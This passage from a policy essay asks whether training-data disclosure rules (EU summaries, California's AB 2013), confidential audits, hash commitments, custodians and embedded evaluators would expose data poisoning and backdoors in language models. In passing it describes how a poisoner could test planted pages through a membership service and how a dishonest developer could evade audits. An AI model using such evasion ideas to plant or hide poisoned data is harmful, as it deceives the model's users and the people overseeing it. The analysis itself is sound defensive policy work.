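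In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls the Swiss consortium behind Apertus unusual for releasing the model's weights, data and training code. Zingg and colleagues list 13 fully transparent models or families, so Mozilla must have looked at different models or applied a stricter standard.

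There is stronger evidence that open training data is rare than that it is becoming rarer. Zingg and colleagues say that legal uncertainty has already made developers less willing to publish training data, but they give no figures. Mozilla's count covers a single moment, and the index's indicators have changed, which makes it hard to separate a trend in data transparency from the overall fall.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

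Some governments now require developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies*, a Stanford paper from January 2026, compares such rules with their goals. It divides data transparency into two levels, documentation and access, with five sublevels. The table adds how each could help someone investigating tampering.

| Level | What the developer provides | Use in a tampering investigation |
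|---|---|---|
| 1a: Dataset information | Size, types of source, cleaning methods, use of synthetic data | Might name a collection that later turns out to be poisoned |
| 1b: Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the developer got the data; vendors, contracts and data workers | Could identify a contractor who had the chance to add poison |
| 2a: Membership access | A yes or no answer on whether a given document is in the dataset | Can confirm a poisoned document that someone has already found |
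| 2b: Subset access | Samples or parts of the dataset | Might reveal a pattern, unless the developer picks only clean samples |
| 2c: Full access | The whole dataset for one or more stages of development | Investigators can search for patterns and trace a known backdoor |

The first fallacy, the specification gap, is requiring less information than a rule needs to achieve its purpose. For example, people who want to know whether a developer used their personal information need membership access, but the researchers found no current policy that requires it. They map disclosures to purposes such as privacy, data quality, copyright and fair treatment of data workers. Tampering is not on their list, and lawmakers don't seem to have written these rules with it in mind.

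The second is the enforcement gap, the assumption that companies will disclose accurately because a law tells them to. The Stanford researchers use food labels as a warning, because many people have proposed "nutrition labels" for AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such testing, and it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Confirming what a language model was trained on is also far harder than measuring the vitamins in food.

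The third is the impact gap, the assumption that accurate disclosure will change how companies behave. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. AI developers can similarly state that their data may contain almost anything. Customers can't do much with that information if every competing model was trained on the same kind of web text.

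### What the EU and California would tell an investigator

The EU's training-data summary and California's AB 2013 both require only documentation, the first level. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that the California law took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU gives developers a template, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California has no standard format and put no agency in charge, though the state's attorney general can probably enforce the law under its general unfair-competition statute, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

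California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowing developers to give the number of data points as a range. OpenAI responded with a short document that lists broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, which says its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some about how it acquires and processes data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and compels speech.

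If the researcher who found the poisoned medical questions checked these documents, a summary might name the collection, and the researcher could then warn the model's users. The summary probably wouldn't specify which version the developer used or which examples survived filtering. If the poison came from an ordinary web page, the developer could truthfully describe it as "publicly available data". If an insider added 250 documents to several billion, the summary would stay the same, since the total would still fall within the same range.

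A dishonest developer could also publish a false summary with little risk. The Stanford researchers note that outsiders can sometimes test whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but can't easily find out whether it left anything out. Website owners can plant unique phrases, called canaries, and later check whether a model has learned them. This might expose a developer who secretly copied a whole website, but it wouldn't reveal poisoned data that the developer wrote itself, because that data would contain no canaries.

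Honest developers also have a reason to be vague. A precise summary can give copyright owners the evidence for a lawsuit that costs far more than California's penalties, so the law may discourage the detail an investigator would want.

A rule to expose tampering could require developers to describe less publicly and preserve more evidence. For example, a developer could publish a hash of the dataset before training, then keep the data, checkpoints and logs for a fixed number of years. The rule should also cover open-weight models. Zingg and colleagues note that the EU AI Act reduces some duties for models under open-source licences, so these models may get less scrutiny.

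### Showing the evidence to fewer people

A developer can show its data, code and weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. Zingg and colleagues suggest this for a country that requires government approval of language models. The developer of a hosted model could also allow unannounced checks that it still serves the approved version. Courts can order similar access. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a US court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work.

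The Stanford researchers warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact phrases and miss reworded copies. An auditor looking for poisoned data usually won't even have a phrase to search for.

However, a confidential auditor can do things the public can't, such as interview engineers, compare training records with access logs, and have parts of the training run repeated on the original machines. If the developer trains deterministically, as DeepSeek says it does, a faithful repeat should produce exactly the same weights. These checks give the auditor a reasonable chance of catching an insider who changed data or weights without approval, because the company also wants to know.

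A dishonest developer is harder to catch because it controls what the auditor sees. Repeating a random sample of the training run can still miss a small amount of poisoned data, and if the auditor repeats none of it, the data they inspect may never have been used to train the model. A government's approval would then give users confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

Cryptographic commitments have fewer drawbacks and can be useful for longer. A developer can publish the root of a hash tree now and open the dataset in ten years, when detection tools may be better and the commercial secrets may have lost their value. Checking the dataset against the root would expose any files an insider had swapped since, and any earlier poison would still be there for investigators to examine. A dishonest developer can still train on other data, but it can't later pass off a more convenient dataset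 as the one it committed to. Someone has to keep the data, though, and a court or regulator needs the power to have it opened. Otherwise a developer under suspicion can refuse, or say that it has lost the files.

The developer could also answer questions about individual documents without releasing the rest of the dataset. If anyone could ask, a poisoner could use the service to check whether a planted page had entered it, and improve the next attempt if it hadn't. It would be safer to limit such questions to approved investigators, or to answer them only after a delay.

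Publishing the pipeline without the data, as Spain's ALIA project does, avoids most of the copyright and privacy risk. Reviewers might then catch an insider who hid something in the training code, but not one who poisoned the data. A dishonest developer could also publish clean code and run different code. Publishing the pipeline reveals its filter, so the developer may lose more in security than it gains in trust. For organisations that want to run and customise their own models, Zingg and colleagues suggest that open weights alone may be the best choice, because users can currently do little with the data and pipeline to check a model's safety.

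Companies could also deposit records with an independent custodian, who would release them to investigators after an incident. The custodian should receive the records during training, so that neither an insider nor the company can rewrite them once a problem comes to light. This would help most against an insider who tries to cover up sabotage. It would do little about entries that were already false when deposited. The custodian would also hold valuable secrets from several companies, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

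In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei proposed this as part of a plan to pace AI development, which is a different task from looking for poisoned data.

Evaluators who work inside a company could be well placed to notice tampering, because they could keep their own copies of hashes and logs as training proceeds, and staff could bring suspicions to them. They would be more likely to expose tampering by an insider than deception by the company itself, since the company decides which systems they can see and can end a voluntary arrangement. They would also need permission to report their findings outside the company. If they only test the finished model's behaviour, they will miss a well-hidden backdoor, just as other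 testers do.

An audit law like Illinois's is harder to withdraw than a promise. Whether a compulsory audit could detect tampering depends on what the auditor examines. An audit of safety policies might reveal that one engineer can change training data without a second person's approval, and fixing that would make tampering harder for an insider. To find tampering that has already happened, the auditor would need the data, the logs and some way to connect them to the weights. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays may also be reluctant to accuse it of fraud.

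The hospital would gain little from any of this for now. The embedded evaluators would work at companies whose main models it can't download, and nobody has promised to audit the medical firm or the third party that compressed the file. A group of hospitals that use the same model could share the cost of a confidential audit of the medical fine-tune. The firm might agree to avoid losing them as users, and the patients' letters would stay private.
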